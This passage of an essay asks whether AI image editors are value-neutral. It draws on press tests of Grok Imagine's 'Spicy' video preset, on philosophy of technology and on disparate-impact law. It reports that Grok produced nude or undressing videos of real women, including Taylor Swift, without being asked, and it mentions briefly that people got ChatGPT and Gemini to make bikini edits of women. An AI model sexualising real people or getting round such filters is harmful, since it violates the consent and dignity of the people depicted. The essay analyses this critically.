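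xAI sold Grok Imagine for general use, which makes it a better test of the neutrality argument. In August 2025 the company added a tool that turned a still picture into a short video, with four presets called Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. A user who picked Spicy did not have to type any further instruction. The model worked out what "spicy" should mean for the person in the picture.

In The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), a reporter asked Grok for "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" and got more than 30 images. The reporter opened one of Swift in a silver skirt and halter top and picked Spicy. The resulting video showed Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing in a thong. Some other attempts only showed her swaying or gesturing at her clothes. When the reporter explicitly asked the image generator for nudes, it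 returned blank squares. So xAI had blocked nudity when users typed a request for it, but Grok produced it for a user who hadn't.

*Grok Imagine's image and video generation feature lets you create 18+ NSFW* (Rocky, 2025) reports that a Gizmodo reporter made about 24 Spicy videos of politicians, celebrities and technology executives. Some came back blurred or with a moderation notice. In the rest, nearly all the women were naked above the waist, while the men mostly just took off their shirts. The men included Jeff Bezos, Barack Obama, Charlie Chaplin and George Washington. The women included Martha Washington, whom *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) also lists among those Grok showed in revealing or nude scenes. Neither Washington was ever photographed, so Grok cannot have learned the difference from photographs of them and must have drawn on what it had learned about women and men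 in general.

Ticong adds that the gap remained when the prompts for men and women were identical. Deadline got similar results from neutral prompts. For "Scarlett Johansson walks the red carpet", Grok made a video of the actress lifting her dress to show her underwear, although it sometimes blocked the result. InsideHook's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Now Generating Deepfake Nudes of Celebrities* reports that Grok showed Timothée Chalamet and Nicolas Cage shirtless on the red carpet.

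These tests come closest to the matched test that would settle step 1, but they are small. The reporters picked the subjects, and the accounts of Gizmodo's test do not include how many of its videos showed women. The tests also used scenes that Grok generated from typed descriptions, and it may behave differently with real photographs.

A defender of neutrality can also dispute what counts as the same operation. A shirtless man and a topless woman have both lost the garment on their upper body, so Grok treated George and Martha Washington alike if the operation is "remove the top", but not if it is "expose what this person would expect to keep covered". Step 1 is neither true nor false until someone picks a description, and a defender will pick the one that makes it true. This reply has limits, because Gizmodo's results also included a fully naked Valerie Solanas, a feminist writer who died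 in 1988, while none of the men is reported to have lost more than a shirt.

Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped to draft legislation on sexual deepfakes, called this misogyny "by design" in the BBC's *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*. The tests don't establish that. xAI did decide to offer a preset for suggestive videos and to let people use it on celebrities, but a company could make both decisions without wanting the tool to show women more naked than men, if its model had already learned to do so.

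### Training data and the limits of uniform operation

A model most likely learns this from its training data. If the pictures of women described as sexy tend to show more of the body than those of men, the model will reproduce the difference when asked for a sexy picture of either. Ding and colleagues note that developers trained the early face-swapping models partly on collections of explicit pictures, mostly of women. Researchers have also found pornography, non-consensual sexualised images or child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, LAION-400M and ImageNet, which developers have used for general-purpose models.

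Image generators depict men and women differently even when nothing in the request is sexual. *Strike a POSE* (2026) compared four generators' images of the same occupations. All four more often showed women idle, posing or framed like a portrait, and more often showed men doing the job, with a hose, a mop or a gavel in hand. One of the four, PixArt-Σ, showed men as the ones working in 18 of 20 occupations, and the pattern rarely reversed even in jobs that mostly women do. The generators differed in which jobs had the widest gap. The rank correlations between them ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, where 1 would mean the same order, so a developer can't rely on an audit of someone else's generator. Gizmodo's results for Grok are likewise poor evidence about Gemini or ChatGPT.

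Sexualisation in an image is harder to measure than the presence of an object such as a mop. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) observed that generated women repeatedly showed more skin, and ran the images through nudity-detection software. The paper warns that such software tends to flag women as suggestive more readily than men. A detector with that bias would show a gap between the sexes even if their clothes were identical.

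In some respects the models treat everyone alike. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found that negatively worded prompts led to more sexualised pictures whatever the gender of the person described. One of the models in that study, F-Lite, was trained only on pictures marked safe for work, so explicit training data may not be the whole cause.

Grok also seems to treat people more uniformly when it edits uploaded photographs than when it makes Spicy videos. It put Musk in a bikini as readily as it did Julie Yukari, and Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes later tests in which it would still strip men. Much of what abusers ask the editor to do is ordinary editing. Fontana and colleagues sorted the requests in conversations they had confirmed as abusive, with many conversations falling into more than one group. In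 60.4 per cent the user wanted a more revealing picture, and in 42.2 per cent less clothing or more nudity. But 28.4 per cent involved a change of costume, 25.5 per cent a visual effect and 20.2 per cent a new pose or camera angle, which are changes people also want in ordinary photographs.

Step 1 is therefore false for DeepNude, doubtful for Grok's Spicy setting, and roughly true for a good general-purpose editor. A critic of that editor has to dispute a later step.

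### Pitt's argument that tools carry no values

A defender could avoid all these tests if no tool can be good or bad in the first place. That is the value-neutrality thesis, according to which artifacts carry no moral values and only their uses can be good or bad. Most philosophers of technology reject it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Its most thorough defender is Joseph Pitt, in a 2014 paper that takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument like this:

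1. An artifact carries a value, in any sense that isn't trivial, only if people can identify the value empirically from the artifact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. So artifacts carry no values, or carry them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, of a kind that moves people to act. To support the second premise, he asks where the value is on an engineering drawing of a road bridge. The drawing gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks one number as moral and the other as technical. He sees bricks and pavement in the finished bridge, and asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" The argument seems to fit an image model even better, since the model is a very large file of numbers, none of them labelled as contempt for women.

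The trivial sense in the conclusion is that artifacts reflect decisions. An engineer who picks a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling over a safer one has weighed money against safety. Pitt accepts this but thinks it shows only that people's decisions involve values, which nobody doubted.

Langdon Winner wrote about the bridge in Pitt's example in 1980. He argued that Robert Moses, the planner behind the Long Island parkways, had made the overpasses too low for buses so that Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport could not reach the beaches. Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography of Moses. Bernward Joerges disputed Caro's evidence in 1999, as did Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that the dispute does not help Pitt, who holds that artifacts cannot carry values. If a planner could have built a racist bridge, Pitt is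 wrong, whatever Moses did. The dispute does matter when judging a real bridge, because if Moses had an innocent reason for the height, such as saving money, the overpasses do not embody racism.

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes use the sea dikes of the Netherlands to argue that at least some artifacts embody a value through their function. A dike's function is to keep out floods, which can hardly be separated from the safety for which people value dikes. A knife's function, by contrast, is to cut, and whether cutting does any good depends on what someone cuts. Van de Poel and Kroes add the condition that the value must come from the object's own physical properties. A rare stamp is valuable, but rarity is not a physical property, so the stamp does not embody its value.

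### How to find a value in a tool

Under Miller's test, a tool embodies such a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a morally loaded function well and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. City benches with high bars between the seats are the kind of case the test covers, because the bars stop homeless people from lying down. They also show how the test can fail, since a council could say that the bars help elderly people stand up. Whether that is a reasonable justification or an excuse depends on facts such as whether the bars are at a useful height and what the council said when it ordered them.

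Miller also attacks the premise that values must be identifiable. In Miller's view, the low bridges and barred benches work so well because most people never notice what they are for. Heyndels replies that something can be hard to notice and still be identifiable. A programmer could tell from X's code whether the platform boosts its owner's posts, even if someone who can't program couldn't. Similarly, nobody can find a preference for naked women in an image model by reading its numbers, but Gizmodo needed only about 24 videos to find one.

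Heyndels agrees with Miller that Pitt is wrong but thinks some of Miller's arguments would not persuade him. Miller observes that a warning sign embodies safety only if it has the right shape and reflects headlights. Pitt could grant this and still say that the metal itself could carry any message. Heyndels thinks Pitt's mistake is to treat artifacts as merely physical objects. An artifact also has a function, which is why a hammer can be a bad hammer. Biologists identify the functions of finches' beaks, and historians do the same for artifacts when they argue about why Moses built low bridges. If researchers can discover what a tool is for, they can often discover that it is for something good or bad.

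The purpose a tool embodies can come from its users rather than its designer. Alfred Nobel probably did not intend dynamite for killing people, but killing is one of the reasons people went on making it. Michael Klenk had objected that van de Poel and Kroes tied a tool's value to its designer's intentions and so could not explain how the value might change. Heyndels answers by counting users' intentions as well, so a tool whose inventor meant well can come to embody a wicked purpose if most people use it for one.

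Heyndels goes further and argues that a tool can embody a value nobody intended if it contributes to a harmful pattern in society. In 2009 a widely watched video showed an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. For Heyndels, the camera goes against fairness even if nobody wanted it to. On the same grounds, an image editor that works the same on everyone could be value-laden if its abuse falls mostly on women.

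The problem with this kind of function is that nearly everything contributes to something. Heyndels makes this point with the example of a water bottle, which contributes to the global economy. Phone cameras contribute to voyeurism, and voyeurs may mostly photograph women. Heyndels asks for systematic data and a check of other explanations before anyone blames a technology, but sets no threshold for how large the contribution must be. Without one, a critic can blame a pen on the same grounds as Grok.

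### What a tool makes easy or tempting

Other philosophers focus less on what a tool is for than on what it does to the people who have it. Peter-Paul Verbeek writes that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman and the person facing it a potential victim. On this view, responsibility for a shooting lies with the person and the gun together. Miller doubts that this proves much, because people experience the same object differently. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, carried a gun as a teenager and felt like a superhero.

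In Klenk's version, a tool makes some actions more likely in given circumstances, and people can have good reason to welcome or regret that, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Researchers can check whether a tool has this effect by comparing what people did before and after it arrived, or with and without one of its features.

There is a good deal of evidence of this kind for image abuse. Fontana and colleagues describe how, before Grok, a person who wanted a sexualised picture of someone had to find a suitable tool, get a photograph and upload it, generate the picture in private, and then publish it elsewhere. Grok reduced all of this to one public reply on X. Prices had already fallen sharply. Gibson and colleagues report, in a study published by the computing association USENIX, that people who made sexual deepfake videos on commission charged $87.50 on average, against $0.64 on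 the undressing websites. The gap is more than a hundredfold, though the prices aren't strictly comparable because a commissioned video may be a more elaborate product. In *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted almost 21 million visits to 31 such sites in May 2025.

Grok's public replies may matter as much as the price. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that many people who request these pictures want to humiliate the woman in front of others, and post the results publicly for that reason. Grok posted the picture under the woman's own post, whereas an editor that returns it privately gives them only part of what they want.

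In a 2014 paper, David Morrow used the economics of such choices to argue against the value-neutrality thesis, which he took to mean that a technology does harm on balance only when its users have wicked preferences. He argued that a new technology can also change incentives so that decent people do harm, for example by overusing something they share or giving in to a short-term temptation. The argument does not fit image abuse very well, since wanting a machine to strip a stranger is already bad, even as a joke. It fits better if users have mixed motives, a possibility Morrow leaves for later work. Plenty of people might like to see a colleague naked, and some who would never spend an evening with photo software, or $87.50, to get the picture will pay 64 cents for it.

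### Three tools compared

These accounts differ most over particular tools. The table applies them to an undressing app, a general-purpose editor without restrictions, and a general-purpose editor that refuses sexualising edits of real people.

| Account | Undressing app | Unrestricted editor | Editor that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Van de Poel and Kroes | Bad, if its function can't be separated from the violation | Neutral, like a knife | Good, like a dike |
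| Miller | Bad, if consenting customers don't explain its features | Neutral | Good, if fear of lawsuits doesn't explain the refusals |
| Heyndels | Bad | Depends on its main use and on whether it adds to inequality | Good |
| Klenk, Verbeek and Morrow | Invites abuse | Depends on where and how people meet it | Discourages abuse |

Pitt gives the same verdict on all three, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use his argument to defend Grok. The careful defender in the first section excused general-purpose editors but not undressing apps. Pitt's argument does not allow that distinction, so anyone who relies on it must also call DeepNude neutral.

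On the other accounts, the undressing app is wrong unless it has a respectable purpose, and the only candidate is making pictures of people who consent. Gibson and colleagues found that 10 of the 20 sites told users somewhere that they needed the consent of the person in the picture, and three of those said so only in the terms of service. But an adult who does consent can already take a nude picture with a camera. The app's main advantage over a camera is that it works on people who would refuse. Some people may want a nude picture of themselves without posing for it, but they don't explain how the app is designed and sold. Nine of the sites offered to put the person in a sex scene, and others invited the user to undress "your girlfriend". By Miller's test, the app embodies a disregard for consent.

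Miller thinks it matters a great deal whether a tool is neutral. If it is, its maker should weigh the good uses against the bad. If it embodies something evil, the maker has a stronger reason not to build it, and a few good uses don't make up for that. His example is the gas chambers and furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which he argues nobody should build again for any purpose. An undressing app is far less extreme, and it has some consenting customers, though few. But weighing its uses would also lead to the conclusion that it shouldn't be built, so a developer can reject the app without settling whether it is neutral.

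The accounts disagree about the unrestricted editor. It passes Miller's test, because a person repairing a wedding picture or trying on a coat needs the same features as an abuser, which keep the face, fill in what was hidden and change the clothes. But the test applies to the features a tool has, and critics object to something this editor's maker left out. Grok's Spicy preset is different. Adult entertainment with invented characters might justify the preset, but it does not justify offering it on a picture of Taylor Swift, and xAI's own policy banned pornographic depictions of real people.

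On Heyndels's account, if most of what people did with Grok's editor in early January 2026 was abusive and most of what they did in March was not, the editor would have embodied an abusive purpose in January and lost it by March. This is an odd way for a tool to be good or bad, though no odder than a pub becoming rough. A developer who wants to claim neutrality on these terms has to find out what people do with the tool, and to whom, even though step 4 of the neutrality argument implies that this is unnecessary.

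Klenk's approach moves the question from the model to the product. The same model could run on a designer's own computer or behind a button on every photograph on X, with results in public. The second arrangement makes abuse much more likely, although the model performs the same operation in both. xAI chose the second, and evidence that the model treats men and women alike cannot show whether that was a good choice.

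The editor that refuses is most like a sea dike, because its refusal is meant to protect people. Miller's test gives a less certain result here, because a company might install the filter only for fear of lawsuits, and then something other than respect for women would justify the feature. The filter would work equally well in either case, which suggests that a tool's embodied values are a poor guide to how much good it does. Real editors also refuse less reliably than this one. Ding and colleagues note that people have got ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis.

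If an editor that refuses some requests reflects a value, so does the choice of an unrestricted one, and a developer cannot call that choice neutral. A defender may answer that having no filter is just the default, as it is for a knife. This is hard to maintain for Grok, because xAI had already written filters for requests about children and for typed requests for nudity. It had decided which requests to block, and it let the bikini edits through.

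A better defence goes back to Pitt's point about triviality. Everything that matters in these verdicts can be stated in terms of people, such as what the makers intended, what the users did and what the company could have known, so calling the tool value-laden may add nothing. Miller answers that values built into an object outlast the people who put them there. Attitudes to race changed, but on Winner's account Moses's bridges went on stopping buses. Miller's answer holds for models that people can download, since ISD found that new versions of removed undressing tools quickly reappear. It is weaker for an editor that runs on its maker's own servers, because the maker can change the filters overnight. For Grok, then, Pitt may be largely right that talk of values in the tool is a roundabout way of talking about xAI's decisions. That does not help xAI, which made those decisions and could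 have reversed them at any time.

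## Disparate impact: when a rule that names no group is still unfair

Step 2 of the neutrality argument is that whatever performs the same operation on everyone treats no group worse. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an employer in 1971, in the case that began the doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a rule that names no group can still be unlawful if its effect on one group is much worse. The more familiar kind of discrimination is disparate treatment, in which someone treats people differently because of a trait such as sex or race. Disparate impact is an obvious doctrine for critics of a content-neutral image editor to use, but courts developed it for employers, and the US government has been trying to get rid of it since April 2025.

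### Griggs and the three-step test

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company gave Black workers at its Dan River power station in North Carolina only labouring jobs, and the best of these paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law against discrimination at work, took effect on 2 July 1965. From that day the company let Black applicants into the other departments, but required new recruits there to have a high school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. The requirements were the same for everyone, but in North Carolina 34 per cent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. When another employer used a set of tests that included these two, 58 per cent of white candidates and 6 per cent of Black candidates passed.

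Willie Griggs and 12 other Black employees sued. The lower courts found that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court did not overturn that finding, but it ruled unanimously for the workers because Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could still use a test with unequal results if the test measured ability to do the job. Duke Power could not show this, and white employees without diplomas had been doing the same jobs well for years.

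Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. It has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
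3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact.

To get past step 1, a worker has to show more than a gap in the numbers. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, where the cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the better-paid staff mostly white, the Supreme Court required the workers to identify the practice that had caused the gap. Likewise, a critic who showed that women are 81 per cent of an image editor's targets would still have to name something the developer does, such as letting any user alter any photograph without asking the person in it.

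### Feeney and effects that everyone could foresee

The US Constitution sets a stricter test than Title VII. Massachusetts used to give military veterans priority for life over everyone else who passed its civil service examinations. Helen Feeney, a state employee, came second in the examination for a post with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the preference moved her down to sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men, because the armed forces had for years taken very few women. Congress had exempted veterans' preferences from Title VII, so Feeney had to argue that the state's law denied women equal protection under the Constitution.

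In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) she lost by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that legislators must have known whom the law would hurt, but held that a discriminatory purpose requires them to have chosen the law "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. A judge may take an obvious effect as evidence of such a purpose, but the majority thought the wish to reward veterans explained this law well enough, and the law also disadvantaged a great many men who had never served. Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought that when an effect is so lopsided and predictable, the state should have to prove that sex played no part.

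Feeney is a much better precedent for xAI than Griggs. Nobody has shown that the company put an edit button on other people's photographs because women would suffer from it. At worst, it went ahead despite a risk it had rated "low". But the judges in Feeney were deciding when a court may strike down a law made by elected legislators, and the majority remarked that the preference might be unwise policy. A developer who cites Feeney has shown only that it had no hostile purpose, which is one of the three things people mean by "neutral".

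### Indirect discrimination in Britain and Europe

British and European Union law call disparate impact indirect discrimination. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone alike is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people who share a characteristic such as sex at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at that disadvantage, and is not "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". European Union law defines it in nearly the same way, and neither definition requires intent to discriminate.

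The leading British case is *Essop v Home Office* (2017). The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, required staff to pass a general skills test for promotion to certain grades. Candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40 per cent of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at about 37 per cent of the rate of younger ones. Nobody could explain the gaps. The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to do so, but the Supreme Court ruled that they only had to show that the test caused a disadvantage. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, added that the reason for a disadvantage need not be unlawful or under the employer's control. For example, women may find a rule about working hours harder to follow because their families expect them to look after the children, and an employer may have to justify the rule even if it did not create that expectation.

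This helps a critic of image editors, because developers also work among habits they didn't create, including some men's habit of picking women to humiliate. But the Home Office could still try to justify its test, and the Supreme Court sent the case back to a tribunal to decide that and other matters.

### The four-fifths rule and its failure for rare harms

Courts and regulators applying Griggs need some idea of how large a gap between groups' selection rates must be. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies issued guidelines with a rule of thumb. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, officials generally treat this as evidence of disparate impact.

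Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply to a company, and it hires 100 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rate is 50 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.6. Because this is below 0.8, the company would have to justify its hiring practice. If it had hired 40 women, the ratio would have been 0.8.

The same calculation goes badly wrong when someone applies it to a rare harm. Suppose that users of an image editor sexualise pictures of 0.1 per cent of men and 0.4 per cent of women. The natural equivalent of being hired is going unharmed:

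| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 50% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Unharmed | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.997 |
| Harmed | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 |

A tool can pass the four-fifths rule even when a woman's risk is four times a man's. If w is the share of women harmed and m the share of men, the ratio of the unharmed rates is (1 − w) / (1 − m), which falls below 0.8 only when w is greater than 0.2 + 0.8m. Even if no men were harmed, the tool would fail the test only if more than a fifth of all women were. In Shultz's count of European parliamentarians, 7.3 per cent of the women and about 0.2 per cent of the men had links to sexual deepfakes or similar material. The unharmed ratio is 0.93, which passes easily, although the women's risk was about 32 times the men's.

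Hiring can produce the same distortion. If 99 per cent of men and 96 per cent of women pass a background check, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.97, but the check rejects women four times as often as men. The 1978 guidelines partly allow for this by letting officials act on smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant.

A developer could instead apply the rule to the rates of harm. Dividing 0.1 by 0.4 gives 0.25, a clear failure. But an editor that harmed one man and two women out of a hundred million of each would also fail, with a ratio of 0.5. The number of people matters too. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, rates of 0.1 and 0.4 per cent mean one man and four women, a difference that could easily be chance. Among a million of each, the same rates mean 1,000 men and 4,000 women, a difference that could not easily be chance. Anyone assessing a rare harm therefore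 needs the relative risk, the number of people harmed, and the difference between the rates, which here is three extra women in every thousand.

### Whether indirect discrimination is wrong in itself

Legislators can forbid a practice for many reasons, so these laws do not settle whether indirect discrimination is morally wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of an employer who fires everybody under five feet ten. The rule mentions only height, and the employer may never have thought about sex, but many more women than men lose their jobs. Discriminating against a woman means, roughly, disadvantaging her because she is a woman. The employer has not done this if "because" refers to his motive, but he has if it refers to whatever explains who lost their jobs, since women are shorter on average.

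Benjamin Eidelson doubts that indirect discrimination is really discrimination. He argues that counting it as such would make the category far too broad. For example, a government that fails to increase spending on middle schools leaves already disadvantaged groups further behind, but it would be odd to call that discrimination. He also thinks the broader definition draws attention away from the central case, in which somebody acts from hatred or a similar attitude. Eidelson does not object to laws against indirect discrimination, which he sees as a way of opening up opportunities for subordinated groups, at some cost to people with economic power such as employers.

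His worry about the schools also applies to technology, and Heyndels's account of values in tools had the same problem. If a worse effect on women were enough to make a product discriminatory, maps and telephones would be discriminatory too.

Deborah Hellman's answer covers fewer products. In Hellman's account, direct discrimination is wrong because it demeans people by expressing that they are worth less than others, which only somebody with power over them can do. Indirect discrimination has a different fault, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. An employer who fires the workers with the least education may be adding to the harm done by schools that discriminated against Black children. The employer did not commit the earlier wrong but becomes implicated in it.

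Users who use an image editor to undress a stranger on X are clearly trying to demean her, yet they have no more power over her than any other user has. Such cases count against Hellman's condition about power, as does Sophia Moreau's example of a male student who keeps a female classmate out of a study group because of her sex. The idea of compounding works better for developers. An editor trained on pictures in which nearly all the people in underwear are women builds on an old imbalance. The idea less clearly covers an editor that undresses men and women equally well, because only the users' preferences carry the earlier injustice forward, not a criterion the developer uses, such as education.

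Moreau holds that discrimination fails to treat people as equals, and that it can do so in several ways. It can keep a group subordinate, for instance through practices that look neutral but suit the dominant group. An edit button designed on the assumption that nobody minds strangers altering their pictures suits people like Musk, for whom the result is a joke. Discrimination can also take away what Moreau calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide how to live without constantly having to treat a trait such as one's sex as a disadvantage. A woman lacks this freedom when she has to think about what men will do with a photograph of herself and her cat before she posts it. Moreau adds that people who discriminate indirectly are negligent, because they give the interests of the group they harm less weight than their own or other people's. On that account, it matters a good deal whether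 a developer asked who would appear in the pictures.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, especially to people who are already badly off. Most of this harm builds up from many small acts, and critics object that any one person's contribution is too small to matter. The objection is weaker against a company whose software published millions of images in nine days. Richard Arneson and Frej Klem Thomsen argue that indirect discrimination does the same kind of harm as direct discrimination and is wrong for the same reason. Lippert-Rasmussen is more sceptical of the category, and the title of a 2022 article of his calls indirect discrimination a useful legal concept but not a useful moral one.

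Several of these theories protect only disadvantaged groups. Hellman's theory applies only when a rule compounds an earlier injustice, and on the prevailing philosophical view a rule discriminates indirectly only if its effect follows from past direct discrimination. Men who receive sexual threats more often than women could then not complain of indirect discrimination, though they would still have been wronged. American law is more even-handed. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that Title VII gives majority and minority groups the same protection against disparate treatment, and the Office of Legal Counsel argues that the same must be true of disparate impact.

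Eidelson's doubts do very little to support the neutrality argument. If treating a group worse means acting out of dislike for it, then step 2 is true, and an editor that works on anyone treats no group worse. But then step 3 is false, since people can do serious wrong without disliking anyone. If treating a group worse includes foreseeable effects, step 2 is false. The argument seems to work only if "worse" changes its meaning between the two steps.

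### The American retreat of 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order has led most directly to a series of repeals under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Title VI does not mention effects, but departments' regulations under it did. The Justice Department repealed its own in December 2025 (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*). The Department of Transportation followed on 10 June 2026 and the Department of Labor on 1 July, according to HR Law Watch. The Department of Education announced its repeal in late July, and the Department of Health and Human Services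 issued one on 24 July.

These repeals matter because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left only the departments able to act on such complaints. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, concludes that people with these complaints are now "effectively without recourse" under Title VI.

Disparate impact under Title VII is harder to remove, because Congress put it in the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel tried to narrow it by interpretation in an opinion of 9 June 2026, which told the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional and that a court may use disparate impact only to detect likely intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove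 that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its federal hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases that summer, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC put repeal of the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, on its agenda for the coming year, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

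The government's main reason is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start deciding by race. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam, on which white candidates had done best, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The U.S. Department of Education argues that schools faced similar pressure because officials under earlier presidents penalised them for disciplining more minority pupils, even when the schools applied the same rules to everyone. The Office adds that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so a strict rule would cast doubt on almost all of them.

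A group of former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July, summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. They object that the Office relies on an opinion by Justice Scalia in Ricci that no other justice joined, ignores how the majority reconciled the two kinds of liability, and offers no evidence that employers make race-based decisions to avoid disparate-impact claims. One of them, the former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the long-standing question of whether a test measures what the job requires is just as useful for software that scores job applications.

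Ricci supports both sides. New Haven did discard the results because of race, so the pressure exists. But the city lost, because the majority required an employer to have a strong basis in evidence that it would be liable before taking such a step. The Office's proposed remedy goes much further. Its list of requirements that courts should presume to be job-related includes aptitude tests and high school diplomas, both of which Duke Power required. The Office can defend Griggs only by suggesting that Duke Power probably did mean to discriminate, given its segregated jobs and the date on which it introduced the tests. That may well be true, but the Supreme Court decided the case on the assumption that Duke Power had no such intent.

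The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private employees can still sue under Title VII. Disparate impact claims also remain available under some state and local laws and under the Fair Housing Act, where the Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 with some safeguards. Even under Title VI, an unequal effect can still be used as evidence of intent, together with facts such as the history of a decision and departures from normal procedure.

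### From employers to toolmakers

These American laws were never much use against image editors, because Title VI does not cover sex discrimination, Title VII covers only employment, and the Fair Housing Act covers only housing. A critic can still borrow their reasoning, but a developer differs from Duke Power in ways that may weaken it.

The most obvious difference is that a developer selects nobody. Duke Power tested Griggs and turned him down, while xAI never considered Julie Yukari. But disparate-impact rules have never been limited to the selection of individuals. Until December 2025, the Justice Department's Title VI regulations also covered an organisation's choice of sites for its facilities, which affects people who never applied for anything, if the effect was to exclude people by race or deny them benefits. Still, an organisation choosing a site knows where the facility will stand,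 whereas a developer releasing an editor does not know which people users will use it on. The developer can know only the pattern of harm, and whether that is enough depends on how strong and predictable the pattern is.

The harm from Grok also passes through users. Griggs is partly similar, because Duke Power had not caused the gap in schooling. North Carolina's segregated schools had, and the company's requirement turned that gap into a gap in jobs. Under Essop in Britain, too, the reason for a disadvantage may lie outside the employer's control. But in Griggs the unequal schooling came first, and the company made the final decision. With Grok, users made a wrongful choice after xAI had released the feature, and without that choice there would have been no harm.

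This makes it harder to show that the developer's practice caused the gap. X had offered its edit button for about a week before the number of images surged, as the bikini requests spread from user to user. So the button alone does not explain the number of images, though users could hardly have made so many so quickly without Grok. A critic of step 2 doesn't need to show that the developer is to blame for what users do with the tool, only the weaker claim that the practice has a worse effect on women.

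The last difference is that an image editor has no job or loan to allocate. An employer with one vacancy has to turn people down, and step 2 of the Griggs test checks whether it does so for a good reason. Undressing a woman in an image doesn't measure anything about her. A developer could justify the practice only by pointing to the editor's other uses, and would have to explain why it can't offer them without the abuse. Here the American and British standards would probably give different answers. Almost any popular feature is "helpful" for a valid business purpose, which would satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel. The British standard requires a "proportionate means", which can be no more harmful than the aim requires, and it is hard to see what aim required letting strangers publicly edit any woman on X into a bikini.

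The lack of a vacancy also creates a legal problem. The Equality Act covers services, but it protects people who want the service, and Yukari had not asked Grok for anything. She did use X, however, so a lawyer could argue that a platform that lets anyone edit any photograph offers women a worse service than men, because women have more to fear from posting. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument.

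In other ways, the critic's case is easier because no job is at stake. When New Haven threw out its promotion exam, the firefighters who had passed lost their chance of promotion. If a developer stops its image editor from undressing anyone, no man loses a job to a woman. The developer also does not have to record anyone's sex, so the government's main complaint against disparate impact has much less force here. Some legitimate users would lose pictures they wanted, but not because they are men.

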